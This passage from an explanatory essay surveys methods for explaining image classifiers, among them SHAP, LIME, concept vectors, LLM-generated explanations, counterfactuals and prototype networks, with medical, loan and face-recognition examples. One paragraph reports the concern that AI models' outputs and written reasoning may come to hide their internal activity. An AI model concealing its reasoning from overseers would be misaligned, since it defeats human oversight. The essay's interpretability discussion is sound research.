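Here x is the image, b is the baseline, F is the class score, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. For the single pixel, the gradient is 1 during the first half of the fade and 0 during the second. Its contribution is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score. In general, the contributions of all the pixels add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score.

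The answer depends on the baseline. A pixel that is black in the image has not changed from a black baseline, so its contribution is always zero. Air is dark on an X-ray, and a collapsed lung typically leaves a dark area without the usual markings, so a black baseline would give little credit to the area a doctor would look at.

Two other methods treat the network as a sealed box and watch what happens when parts of the image disappear. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, first divides the image into patches of similar pixels. It then hides random selections of patches and records the score each time. Finally, it fits a simple formula to these results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original:

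score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and each w becomes that patch's value on the heat map. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered versions of each X-ray and filled the hidden patches with zeros.

SHAP, from Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It considers every order in which the patches could be revealed and credits each patch with the average amount by which it raises the score:

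φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S with i) − F(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of patches that does not include patch i, where |S| is the number of patches in the set and n is the number in the whole image. Suppose one patch contains the left border of the heart and another the right border, and the score for an enlarged heart is 0 with neither visible, 1 with either alone and 6 with both. Such a case is not unusual, because measuring a width requires both ends. The left patch adds 1 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 3. The right patch also gets 3. The shares add up to 6, as they should, but the heat map shows two equally warm patches and doesn't indicate that the high score required both borders to be visible together.

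With 50 patches there are more than a million billion possible sets, so in practice SHAP has to estimate. Chapagai and colleagues used a version related to integrated gradients, with 50 other X-rays as baselines. This avoids the problem with black pixels, but it changes the question to why the patient's X-ray scored differently from those 50.

Hiding patches requires no access to the weights, which is a large practical advantage. A court-appointed expert could run LIME on a system whose provider refuses to disclose its weights, as long as the expert could submit a thousand altered images and see the scores. But an X-ray with blank patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it treats real X-rays.

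### Why a husky, and why not a shih-tzu

All these methods are meant to show why the network gave its answer, but "why" is ambiguous. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "why a husky?" from "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" and from the broader "why a dog?". Fur texture may help to tell a husky from a shih-tzu without helping to tell a dog from a cat.

The toy network shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose that the score of 1.5 was for "husky", and that the network also has a class "shih-tzu" with weights of 2 and −2:

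| | Husky | Shih-tzu | Husky minus shih-tzu |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Top row | 8  0 | 8  0 | 0  0 |
| Bottom row | 0  −2 | 0  −4 | 0  2 |
| Average (class score) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The map for "husky" highlights the top left corner, but that corner counts equally for a shih-tzu, so it doesn't affect the choice between the breeds. The difference comes entirely from the bottom right corner, which counts against both breeds but less against the husky. Someone who asks why the network chose husky over shih-tzu and receives the husky map will look in the wrong corner. If it is a Grad-CAM map, the bottom right corner will be blank.

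Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, as engineers normally use them, address only why a network predicted a single class. Contrast-CAM, which *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) describes, keeps the structure of Grad-CAM but computes the weights for a pair of classes, to show why the network predicted one rather than the other. Elisha and colleagues argue that people rarely want to know only "why this class?" and may misread a map if nobody tells them which comparison it makes. A caption stating the comparison would partly fix this.

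The suspect may well ask a question of this kind, namely why the search ranked him above the next man on the list. One could answer by mapping the difference between the two similarity scores. The courier's question fits this form less well, because he wants to know why today's selfie failed when yesterday's passed, which compares two photographs rather than two classes. DenseNet-121 scores each finding separately, so the patient's question is why it flagged a lesion instead of leaving it unflagged. Part of the answer is the threshold, which no heat map shows.

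### From where to what

Even a heat map suited to the right question only marks an area of the image. If it highlights the heart, the network may have responded to the heart's size, a pacemaker or the wires lying across the chest. *Concept methods* are intended to identify which of these features influenced the network.

Been Kim and colleagues proposed one of the best known in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, an engineer collects some pictures of stripes and some random pictures, runs them all through the network and records the numbers in one layer. The engineer then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of numbers. The direction that crosses this boundary towards the stripes is the *concept activation vector*, v. For each picture of a zebra, the test is whether a small step in that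 direction raises the zebra score:

sensitivity = (gradient of the class score at that layer) · v

The result is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity. A hospital could use the same procedure to check whether pacemakers raise the score for an enlarged heart. This would help an auditor who suspected that they do. It would help a patient less, because the result describes a whole class of images and covers only concepts that somebody thought to collect pictures of.

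*Concept relevance propagation*, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, starts from a single decision and requires no list of concepts. It builds on an older technique that sends the class score backwards through the network. Each unit divides the share of the score it receives, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit receives 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they get 4 and 2. Concept relevance propagation records how much relevance reaches each feature map in a chosen layer, and can trace the relevance of a single feature map down to the pixels. For each important feature map, the engineer gets its share of the relevance, a separate heat map, and images from other predictions in which it was especially relevant. If all those images contain scales, the feature map presumably responds to scales.

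This treats each feature map as one concept, but some maps may not be, such as the one in ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that almost none of the units in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret, but that 99–100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. The change is striking, but the essay is informal and the figure depends on what counts as a single concept. The result also does little to support explaining networks afterwards. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, so the owner of an old network would have to replace it to get the benefit.

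### A language model puts the concepts into words

Somebody still has to look at the reference images for every feature map that matters and name what they have in common. In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o for this, aiming to produce text that lay people could read. They explained VGG-16, a network trained on everyday photographs.

Concept relevance propagation first picks out the five feature maps most relevant to a prediction. For each one, the language model receives the reference images and names the pattern they share. It then receives the original photograph with the relevant area highlighted, and describes how the pattern relates to that area and how the area relates to the prediction. Finally, it condenses the five descriptions into a summary, without access to any images and with instructions to add nothing new.

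For a photograph that VGG-16 had classified as an American chameleon with 86% confidence, the summary attributed 40.62% to "lizards", 21.35% to elongated shapes, 21.29% to green leaves or stems, 8.60% to scaly texture and 8.14% to circular holes. The reference images for the circular-holes feature map included cassette reels and birdhouses, and the highlighted area in the photograph was the lizard's eye. A lay reader can learn from the summary that the foliage contributed to the classification, which a heat map of the whole prediction might have suggested, but not in words.

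The percentages add up to exactly 100, although every convolutional layer of VGG-16 has at least 64 feature maps. So they must be shares of what the top five feature maps contributed, but a reader would naturally take them for shares of the whole decision.

Another example shows the language model guessing. For a photograph of a cheeseburger, one of the five feature maps had reference images of wooden sticks and matchsticks, and the highlighted area contained French fries. The language model wrote that the fries resembled the sticks, and that they supported the prediction because people often serve fries with cheeseburgers. The resemblance is visible in the images, but the pairing of fries with cheeseburgers is general knowledge about food, and neither the relevance figures nor the highlighted area shows that VGG-16 had learned it. The instructions encourage such guesses by telling the language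 model to look for things that commonly occur together, even when the concept is absent from the picture. They also allow it to answer that a concept is irrelevant or wrongly associated, but it is fluent enough to connect most pairs of things.

Kůr and colleagues tested the texts on 21 volunteers, using eight photographs drawn at random from the ImageNet collection. For each photograph, the volunteers saw the prediction, the five concepts with their highlighted areas and reference images, and the text. They answered four questions about each concept and three about the summary:

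| Statement | Agree | Not sure | Disagree |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| The concept describes a pattern common to the reference images | 78% | 10% | 11% |
| The description identifies the highlighted areas | 61% | 13% | 26% |
| The explanation of the concept's presence is reasonable | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| That explanation is useful for understanding the prediction | 65% | 15% | 21% |
| The summary contains only information from the descriptions | 83% | 10% | 7% |
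| The summary is helpful for understanding the prediction | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| The summary is more helpful than the descriptions | 33% | 35% | 33% |

The averages don't show how steeply the ratings dropped after the most relevant concept. For that concept, 85% of volunteers agreed that the description identified the highlighted areas, and 92% found the explanation useful. For the other four concepts, both figures were between 52% and 58%. Volunteers would have rated a text higher if it covered only the first concept, but the text for the chameleon would then have omitted the leaves.

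Kůr and colleagues interpret the 61% as doubt about whether the highlighted areas were in the right place. But the question was about the description of those areas, so some volunteers may have accepted the area and rejected the words. Volunteers who accepted the description were much happier with the rest. When they accepted the pattern too, they found the explanation useful in 89% of cases, and in 92% if they also thought it reasonable.

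These numbers are encouraging for a first attempt, but they measure only people's impressions of the texts. Nobody had to predict how VGG-16 would classify another photograph or pick out a false explanation, and no comparison group saw only heat maps. The volunteers could also check the text against the picture, since anyone can see whether a bright patch covers a lizard's eye. The patient would find this much harder. If she read that the network had recognised "hazy opacity" in her lower left lung, she could not tell whether the highlighted patch was hazy.

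LLEXICORP also has no step that checks the words against the network. A newer technique from the AI company Anthropic has one, but it is for language models, not image networks. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modules together. One turns a list of numbers from inside a language model into text, and the other estimates the numbers from that text alone. The closer the estimates are to the original numbers, the more information the text must have carried. According to Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *natural language autoencoders*, an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English queries in other languages, and these texts helped researchers find the training data involved.

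Rebuilding the numbers is still only an indirect check on whether a text is faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, so a text could contain false statements as long as the second module could decode it. A hospital also could not simply apply the method to DenseNet-121, because both modules begin as copies of the language model under study and DenseNet-121 cannot generate text.

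When Anthropic's researchers used such texts to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they corroborated the findings with independent methods. Jack Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has since shifted from a long-term effort to fully understand its models' mechanisms towards work that should help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is the concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of what goes on inside them, which Lindsey says makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect the internal activity directly. A patient who receives a paragraph about her X-ray can't inspect the network or corroborate the text, so the hospital would have to check such texts independently before offering her one as the reason for her result.

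## The case for telling people what would have changed the decision

A hospital could tell a patient what would have had to be different for her X-ray not to be flagged, without explaining the network's internals. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Two of the three had recently argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation, but they still wanted people to get something useful.

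In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan with £45,000. She now knows that she was refused because of her income. If she really earns £50,000, she can contest the decision, because the lender had the wrong figure. If the figure is right, she can apply again after a pay rise. She can do all this without knowing how the model works.

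The lender does not have to disclose its model's weights or any other customer's data to provide a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues therefore wanted organisations to provide counterfactuals on request for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even when a human takes part. That would have covered the patient and the suspect, whom Article 22 mostly leaves out. The EU's judges later accepted this kind of answer for profiling like CK's, but they did not extend it to every decision. Wachter and colleagues also acknowledged that a counterfactual is not enough for someone who needs to know how a system works or whether it is biased against a group.

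### Finding the smallest change

To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for altered data x′ that gets the wanted score while staying as close as possible to the person's real data x:

minimise over x′: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's score, y′ is the score the person needs, and d measures the distance between the real data and the altered data x′. The computer finds the best x′, raises λ to penalize missing the score more heavily, and repeats until the score is close enough. This search is much like training, except that it adjusts the data and holds the weights fixed.

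The result depends heavily on the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all the features (the separate items of data, such as income), after dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies among people:

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the middle value when one lists how far each person is from the median. Take an invented lender whose score is income plus twice savings, both in thousands of pounds, and which approves loans at 50. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 2.5 scores 35. Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 3 for savings:

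| Distance | Nearest change that gets the loan |
|:---|:---|
| Sum of changes, each divided by its MAD | Income of £45,000 |
| Plain sum of changes | Savings of £10,000 |
| Sum of squared changes | Income of £33,000 and savings of £8,500 |

All three answers are true, but each would lead her to do something different. Whoever chooses the distance measure in effect decides which advice she gets. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, since the nearest may not be the most helpful.

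They tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For one black student with an exam score of 28, the smallest change that would have produced an average prediction was to have scored 33.5 and been white. This is worthless as advice but strong evidence for a complaint, much like the reasons that emerged in the Svea Ekonomi case. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways the prediction could have changed.

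At first, the search also produced students whose race was coded as 0.3 or −0.4, although the data allowed only 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by restricting race to those two values. Nobody can write a similar rule for which grids of pixels could be photographs.

### Why the nearest image looks the same

Many image networks take a colour picture of 224×224 pixels. Each pixel has three brightness values, so there are 150,528 inputs, which engineers often scale to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that the network gives a picture a score of 1, and that it would change its answer if the score fell to 0. Suppose also that, for small changes, the score is linear and every input has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If the search moves each input slightly in the direction that lowers the score, the change it needs is

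1 / (150,528 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00066 per input

An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, so one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The change is less than a fifth of that, so a person can't tell the nearest counterfactual from the original. No single input matters much, but there are so many that tiny changes to them add up to a different answer.

An ordinary image file could not store this counterfactual, because rounding to whole grey levels would turn it back into the original. If the search can use only whole levels, it has to change about 25,500 inputs, or one in six, by one level each, which nobody would notice either.

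Adding up plain changes tends to produce short, readable answers for loans, but it doesn't solve the problem here. The 150,528 tiny changes add up to 100. If the score stayed linear that far, moving 100 inputs from 0 to 1 would have the same effect at the same distance. The patient would then see some specks scattered over her X-ray, and she would learn no more from them than from the invisible change.

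Real networks are not linear, but they have the same weakness. Researchers call images altered to exploit it *adversarial examples*, and mostly study them as a way to fool networks. Wachter and colleagues discuss DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, and call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". They conceded that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable explanations until researchers could better describe what real images have in common. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) still found that standard gradient-based methods were prone to producing adversarial examples.

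A counterfactual that changes an image too slightly for a person to see can still be faithful, because the network really would have given the other answer. But a patient who received two X-rays that look identical, one flagged and one not, would learn only that tiny changes can alter the network's answer. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which concerns detectors of faked images, therefore requires a counterfactual to make a noticeable and plausible change, and classes anything less as an adversarial attack.

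### Letting a generator draw the change

The usual way to get a visible change is to use a second model trained to produce realistic images. Goldwasser and Hooker search through such a model's compact representation of an image rather than the pixels. A small step there tends to alter something a person can see, such as the shape of a digit or a feature of a face. They tried this on handwritten digits and celebrity photographs, and also calculated which named properties of the image had changed most.

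Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MedDiME*, did something similar for medical images with a *diffusion model*, which learns to make images by removing noise in small steps. Their program compresses a 512×512-pixel picture into 16,384 numbers and adds noise to them. It then removes the noise step by step, using the classifier's gradient to push each step towards the target class. It applies these pushes mainly to the 20% or 30% of places where the gradient is strongest, and keeps the original elsewhere. In skin photographs, 96.6% of the altered images switched the classifier's answer between melanoma and harmless mole.

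The classifier that guides this process takes the compressed numbers as input instead of the picture, so a hospital could not simply use the network it already has.

Counterfactuals are also limited by what the generator can draw. For chest X-rays, Zeng and colleagues tested only the removal of pacemakers, because diffusion models still have trouble drawing convincing ones. A network could be more likely to report an enlarged heart when it detects a pacemaker. For a patient in whom it found no enlarged heart, the most revealing counterfactual would then be the same X-ray with a pacemaker added. A generator that cannot draw pacemakers will probably enlarge the heart instead. If that flips the decision, as it may well do, the counterfactual is true but makes the network look more sensible than it is.

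Running the altered image through the network proves that the changes together flip the decision, but it doesn't show which of them mattered. If the generator shrinks the heart, brightens the lungs and smooths a rib all at once, the patient cannot know whether smoothing the rib alone would have flipped the decision.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black box with another. They tested two generators, an older generative adversarial network and a diffusion model, on brain scans and skin photographs. The adversarial network flipped most of the decisions, but its altered images resembled one another far more than the originals had. It had apparently learned a single change that worked on everyone's images. Pixel by pixel, its altered brain scans differed more from their originals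 than 99% of pairs of scans in the collection differed from each other. Some of the diffusion model's images showed a different sample altogether.

Their alternative needs no generator. It starts from scans that the classifier has labelled as showing a tumour, and finds the smallest set of pixels in each that is enough to produce that label. For a new scan labelled "no tumour", the program finds the most similar tumour scan and takes the brightness values of the pixels in that scan's set. It shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the new scan towards those values in steps, rerunning the classifier after each one. If the label never changes, it tries a larger rectangle. With the better of two ways of choosing the pixels, this changed the label for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin photographs while keeping the images fairly close to the originals.

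The resulting picture may not look like a real tumour. Kelly and colleagues argue that this is a strength when checking a classifier, because if a smudge is enough to produce a diagnosis, an auditor should see the smudge. That is convincing for auditors, but patients will struggle to interpret a smudge, which brings back part of the old problem. The method also depends on a varied collection of earlier scans, and Kelly and colleagues have yet to test whether clinicians find the pictures useful. As tested, it only turns negative results into positive ones, so it could help a patient whose tumour the network had missed but not a patient the network had flagged.

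Realism is easier to test than faithfulness, which may be why researchers have concentrated on it. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) criticize existing methods for focusing too narrowly on image quality or small changes. For *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), radiologists rated breast X-rays from which a diffusion model had removed the lesions, and often gave real and altered images the same middling marks for realism. The researchers chose not to compare the classifier's predictions for each pair, because they thought this would reveal little about what it had learned. The altered images may be good mammograms, but their realism doesn't make them better explanations.

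*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a more relevant check, which is to retrain the classifier and count how many of the counterfactuals also flip the new version's decision. A change that exploits accidental details of one set of weights will usually fail. This is a sensible way to filter out adversarial examples, but it could also discard a genuine quirk of the network that decided the patient's case, which she has an interest in knowing about.

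### Changing the photograph, not the face

Computer scientists use the term *recourse* for a person's ability to get a different decision by changing something within their control. The patient has none, because she cannot change her lungs before the next X-ray. A counterfactual might still help her contest the flag. If smoothing out a fold of skin in the image is enough to remove the flag, she has a good reason to ask a radiologist to look at that spot again.

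She could also mistake a counterfactual image for a forecast of how the disease would develop in her, when it shows only what would make the classifier report the disease. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of generated retinal images, suggests that such images could help educate patients about the consequences of their actions. A hospital that showed her one would have to explain the difference very clearly.

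The courier is in a better position because he can take another selfie. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, gives as an example the question of how a face would need to change to no longer match. His question is the opposite one, and an unrestricted search might answer it by giving him a narrower nose. The platform should search only through a list A of things he can do, such as facing a window, holding the phone level or loosening the strap:

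find the easiest action a in A for which similarity(selfie after a, stored photograph) ≥ threshold

The platform could estimate what each action does by using pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In *CounterFace*, Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2024) built such pairs from synthetic faces to test face recognition systems. A platform could measure how far a helmet strap lowers the similarity by using pairs that show the same face with and without the strap. It would still have to confirm that the strap was the problem in the courier's own selfie.

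The suspect has little use for advice, and the police would have good reason not to tell people how to avoid a match. He also cannot dispute the data as a loan applicant can, because the old photograph really is of him. The counterfactual most likely to help him is about the still from the shop camera. If cropping it slightly differently would have dropped him from second place to fortieth, his lawyer could argue that the match was fragile. That would weaken the evidence against him, though it would not show that he was somewhere else.

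Some people have no recourse even when the data consists of ordinary facts about them. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) examined models that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Of the defendants predicted to reoffend, 17.3% would have received the same prediction with a cleared criminal record, mainly because of their age at release and a label marking them as drug abusers, which the test treated as fixed. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) warns that predictions people cannot change can shut them out of credit and jobs, and proposes checking for such predictions across whole groups of possible applicants before anyone applies.

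One response is to measure recourse directly. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) scores each feature by the share of permitted changes to it that would lead to the decision the person wants. A score of 1 means that any permitted change works, and 0 means that none does. Under this proposal, only people who can change the outcome would receive an explanation that highlights features. This protects the others from false hope, but it would be better to tell them that they can't change the outcome than to tell them nothing. A defendant would have much better grounds for complaint if the court told him that nothing he could do would alter the prediction. The court would first have to check combinations of changes, because every feature can also score 0 when he must change two things together.

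### Three things an applicant takes for granted

People who do have recourse often need time to use it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She works out that with an income of $55,000 she could save $5,000 a year, and plans to reapply at 34.

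Her plan depends on assumptions that the bank's statement does not support. Let f be the bank's score and t its threshold, so the bank refuses anyone with f(x) < t. Let x₀ be the applicant's data and x_C the counterfactual.

*Monotonicity* means that more of a good thing does no harm. If $14,000 is enough, she expects $16,000 to be enough too. Take a set of approved cases that includes x_C. The set is monotonically increasing in feature j if, for every case x in it,

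f(x + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0

where eⱼ stands for a change to feature j alone.

*Stability of the counterfactual* means that the advice survives small changes in everything else. She will be two years older when she reapplies, and her income will be different. Formally, there must be a list of lower limits l and a list of upper limits u, with x_C between them, such that

f(x) ≥ t for all x with l < x < u

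The limits form a box around the counterfactual, and the bank approves everyone inside it.

*Stability around the input* means that the same advice works for similar people. She might expect it to hold for others aged 30 to 35 with incomes of $45,000 to $55,000 and less than $5,000 in the bank. This requires a box around x₀ in which the bank refuses everyone now but would approve them after the same change:

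f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)) for all x with l < x < u

A complex model can violate all three. Günther and colleagues show an income-prediction model in which working a certain number of extra hours flips the prediction and working still more flips it back. They prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is not informative in their technical sense, even if monotonicity holds.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) had already identified stability and monotonicity as assumptions behind such advice. It added a third, that decisions have only two outcomes, but an applicant who follows the advice may get her loan at a very high interest rate. A recession may also lead the bank to change its model while she is saving. Some scholars have therefore argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, and Wachter and colleagues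 suggested that companies could agree by contract to honour one for a set period. A promise would protect her if the model changed, but she would still need to know what else has to stay the same.

### A loan card

Günther and colleagues want the provider of an explanation to supply that information on an *explanation card*. The applicant has no means of checking whether the three assumptions hold, whereas the bank can examine its own model. Their example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data from the days of the Deutschmark (DM). The card has four paragraphs:

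| Paragraph | What the applicant learns |
|:---|:---|
| Decision and counterfactual | The system refused her because she has no savings. She should open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. |
| Stability of the counterfactual | The advice holds as long as she has more than 100 DM in savings and does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other credits make no difference. |
| Further caveat | Changes to other things, such as her job or the number of people who depend on her, may lead to another refusal. |
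| Stability around the input | Applicants under 26.5 years with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and the same advice. |

The second paragraph is the most valuable. Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could undo the benefit of a savings account, and many people might open both on the same visit to the bank. With the rule in writing, the applicant can avoid opening the checking account or ask the bank to justify the rule. The card is less helpful about age, the one thing certain to change. An applicant who turns 27 before she reapplies cannot tell whether the advice still holds.

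The bank can calculate these limits exactly because its model is a decision tree. Each yes-or-no question on the way to an approval sets a limit, such as savings above 100 DM, and the limits on one path together form the box. For the last paragraph, a program keeps only the part of the refusal box from which the recommended change leads into the approval box. A decision tree makes the method easy to demonstrate, but it is also the kind of model for which such explanations are least necessary, since anyone can read its path.

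A second card, for doctors, covers SHAP. In Günther and colleagues' example, age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and usually a higher one for older patients. A doctor might conclude that the predicted risk of heart disease rises with age, but in one case they found that the predicted risk fell as age rose, because changing the age also changed the SHAP values of other features. To detect such cases, the card's software varies the age of 50 similar patients and plots the largest and smallest effects on the prediction as two lines. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to draw that conclusion.

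Günther and colleagues designed both cards for tabular data and leave it to future studies to test whether the cards prevent misunderstandings. For images, the formal conditions are too easy to meet. In the earlier network with 150,528 inputs, doubling the invisible change lowers the score from 1 to −1. Every input in the new image can then move by up to 0.00066 in either direction, even all at once, without reversing the decision, so the image is a stable counterfactual by the definition above. An accurate card would have to say that the counterfactual holds only while no brightness value changes by more than about a sixth of a grey level, and the courier's next selfie will differ from the last by far more than that, even if he sits still.

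A card he could use would have to give its limits in terms of straps, angles and light. The platform could photograph volunteers under many conditions and report how often the check succeeded with the strap off, and how dim the light could get before the check began to fail. These measurements would lack the guarantee that the decision tree allows, but he could act on them before his next shift.

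## The case for building networks whose reasoning can be read

Anyone can read the decision tree behind the loan card. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on readable models wherever possible. She opposes using *black boxes*, models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or that their owners keep secret. A model is *interpretable by design* if its builders constrain it so that people can read its steps without a separate procedure to reconstruct them.

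### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong." If a separate explanation agreed with a black box in every case, it would be the same model in another form, and the organisation could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that is simpler than the black box must therefore differ from it somewhere. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell those people that theirs is wrong.

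An explanation may match every prediction a model makes and still give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in her datasets, so a simple explanatory model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions of a model that does not. A defendant who was told that the original model predicted his arrest because he was black would then have been given a false reason.

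This argument works against explanations that stand in for the model, such as LIME's simple formula, which imitates the network around one image. It is weaker against class activation maps, which divide up the network's actual score, and counterfactuals, which are true if the network would change its answer as described. Neither kind could replace the network, because each explanation covers a single decision, but an incomplete account is not necessarily wrong. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that explanations of single decisions can complement an understanding of the whole model and bring out details that a general account would miss.

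Rudin also objects that explanations leave out information, and for images this objection is stronger. She shows two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the first would think it explained the answer. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), which responds to such critics, reports that some of them regard these explanations as mere rationalisations that keep users from asking questions.

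But Rudin describes a network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which refers to the equipment, and concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. By her own account, then, post-hoc explanations have some use. Her case depends on whether a readable model could do the job just as well.

### The claim that accuracy need not suffer

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her best evidence comes from tabular data whose variables have clear meanings. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 items of information. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results and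 then correct the data made a much bigger difference.

She also offers a reason to expect such models elsewhere. Take all the models whose error is within a small margin θ of the best:

Rashomon set = { models f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ }

If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. That is plausible for data in a table with twenty columns, but the argument depends heavily on that "probably", and even an enormous set may contain no readable model.

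Images are harder because a pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep networks bring major gains here and that interpretability is much harder to define. She therefore claims only that builders can give a computer vision network some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, and her evidence is a design she helped develop.

### Matching an image with stored patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained a *prototype network*, called ProtoPNet, to recognise 200 species of birds. Ordinary convolutional layers turn a photograph into a grid of 7×7 cells, each with a list of between 128 and 512 numbers. The network also stores ten prototypes for each species. A prototype is a list of the same length, and the network compares it with all 49 cells and keeps the best match:

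similarity = largest value over all cells of log[ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

Here d is the distance between the cell's numbers and the prototype's, and ε is a tiny constant. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The score for a species is a weighted sum of the similarities.

At first, the prototypes are just numbers with no clear meaning. During training, a program replaces each prototype with the numbers of the closest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype has a picture. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the network matched the head with a stored woodpecker head (similarity 6.499) and the wing with a stored wing (4.392). The network adds up these scores to reach its answer, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

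*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, distinguishes networks that match parts of a scan from those that match the scan with complete patient examples. With the second kind, a patient could learn that the network had flagged her X-ray because it resembled those of three earlier patients, and her doctor could check what those patients turned out to have, but the hospital would be showing her other people's medical images.

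Showing the courier his selfie beside his stored photograph would not tell him why the network rated them so different. A prototype network has the same problem with every patch, because it shows that two patches are alike but not in what respect.

### Patches that are alike only for the network

Two image patches may be similar to the network in a way that people cannot see. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained ProtoPNet on the same birds after saving the training images of 100 of the species as heavily compressed JPEG files. To a person, the compressed and original images look almost the same. When the researchers replaced a compressed test photograph with the original, the photograph's similarity to the stored patches dropped sharply. The network had been relying partly on traces of compression, but its explanation, which showed one bird's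 head next to another, did not reveal this.

Hospitals also save and process images in different ways. Hoffmann and colleagues consider the problem more serious in medical imaging, because people notice an absurd match between birds far more easily than one between medical images. A patient who saw two similar grey patches would have no reason to suspect that the file format had affected the match.

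The location can also mislead. Surrounding pixels affect each cell, so the score for a box drawn over the wing may depend partly on the head.

Defenders can reply that training can make the matches more robust. Hoffmann and colleagues added altered images to the training data, which helped but reduced accuracy. They present their results as a warning and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. Later designs still raise this concern. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) got a newer prototype network to name bird species with 85% accuracy using pictures of cars as its prototypes.

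### Predicting named concepts first

Another design uses words in place of pictures. A *concept bottleneck network* first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, then decides from that list alone:

concepts = g(image)

answer = f(concepts)

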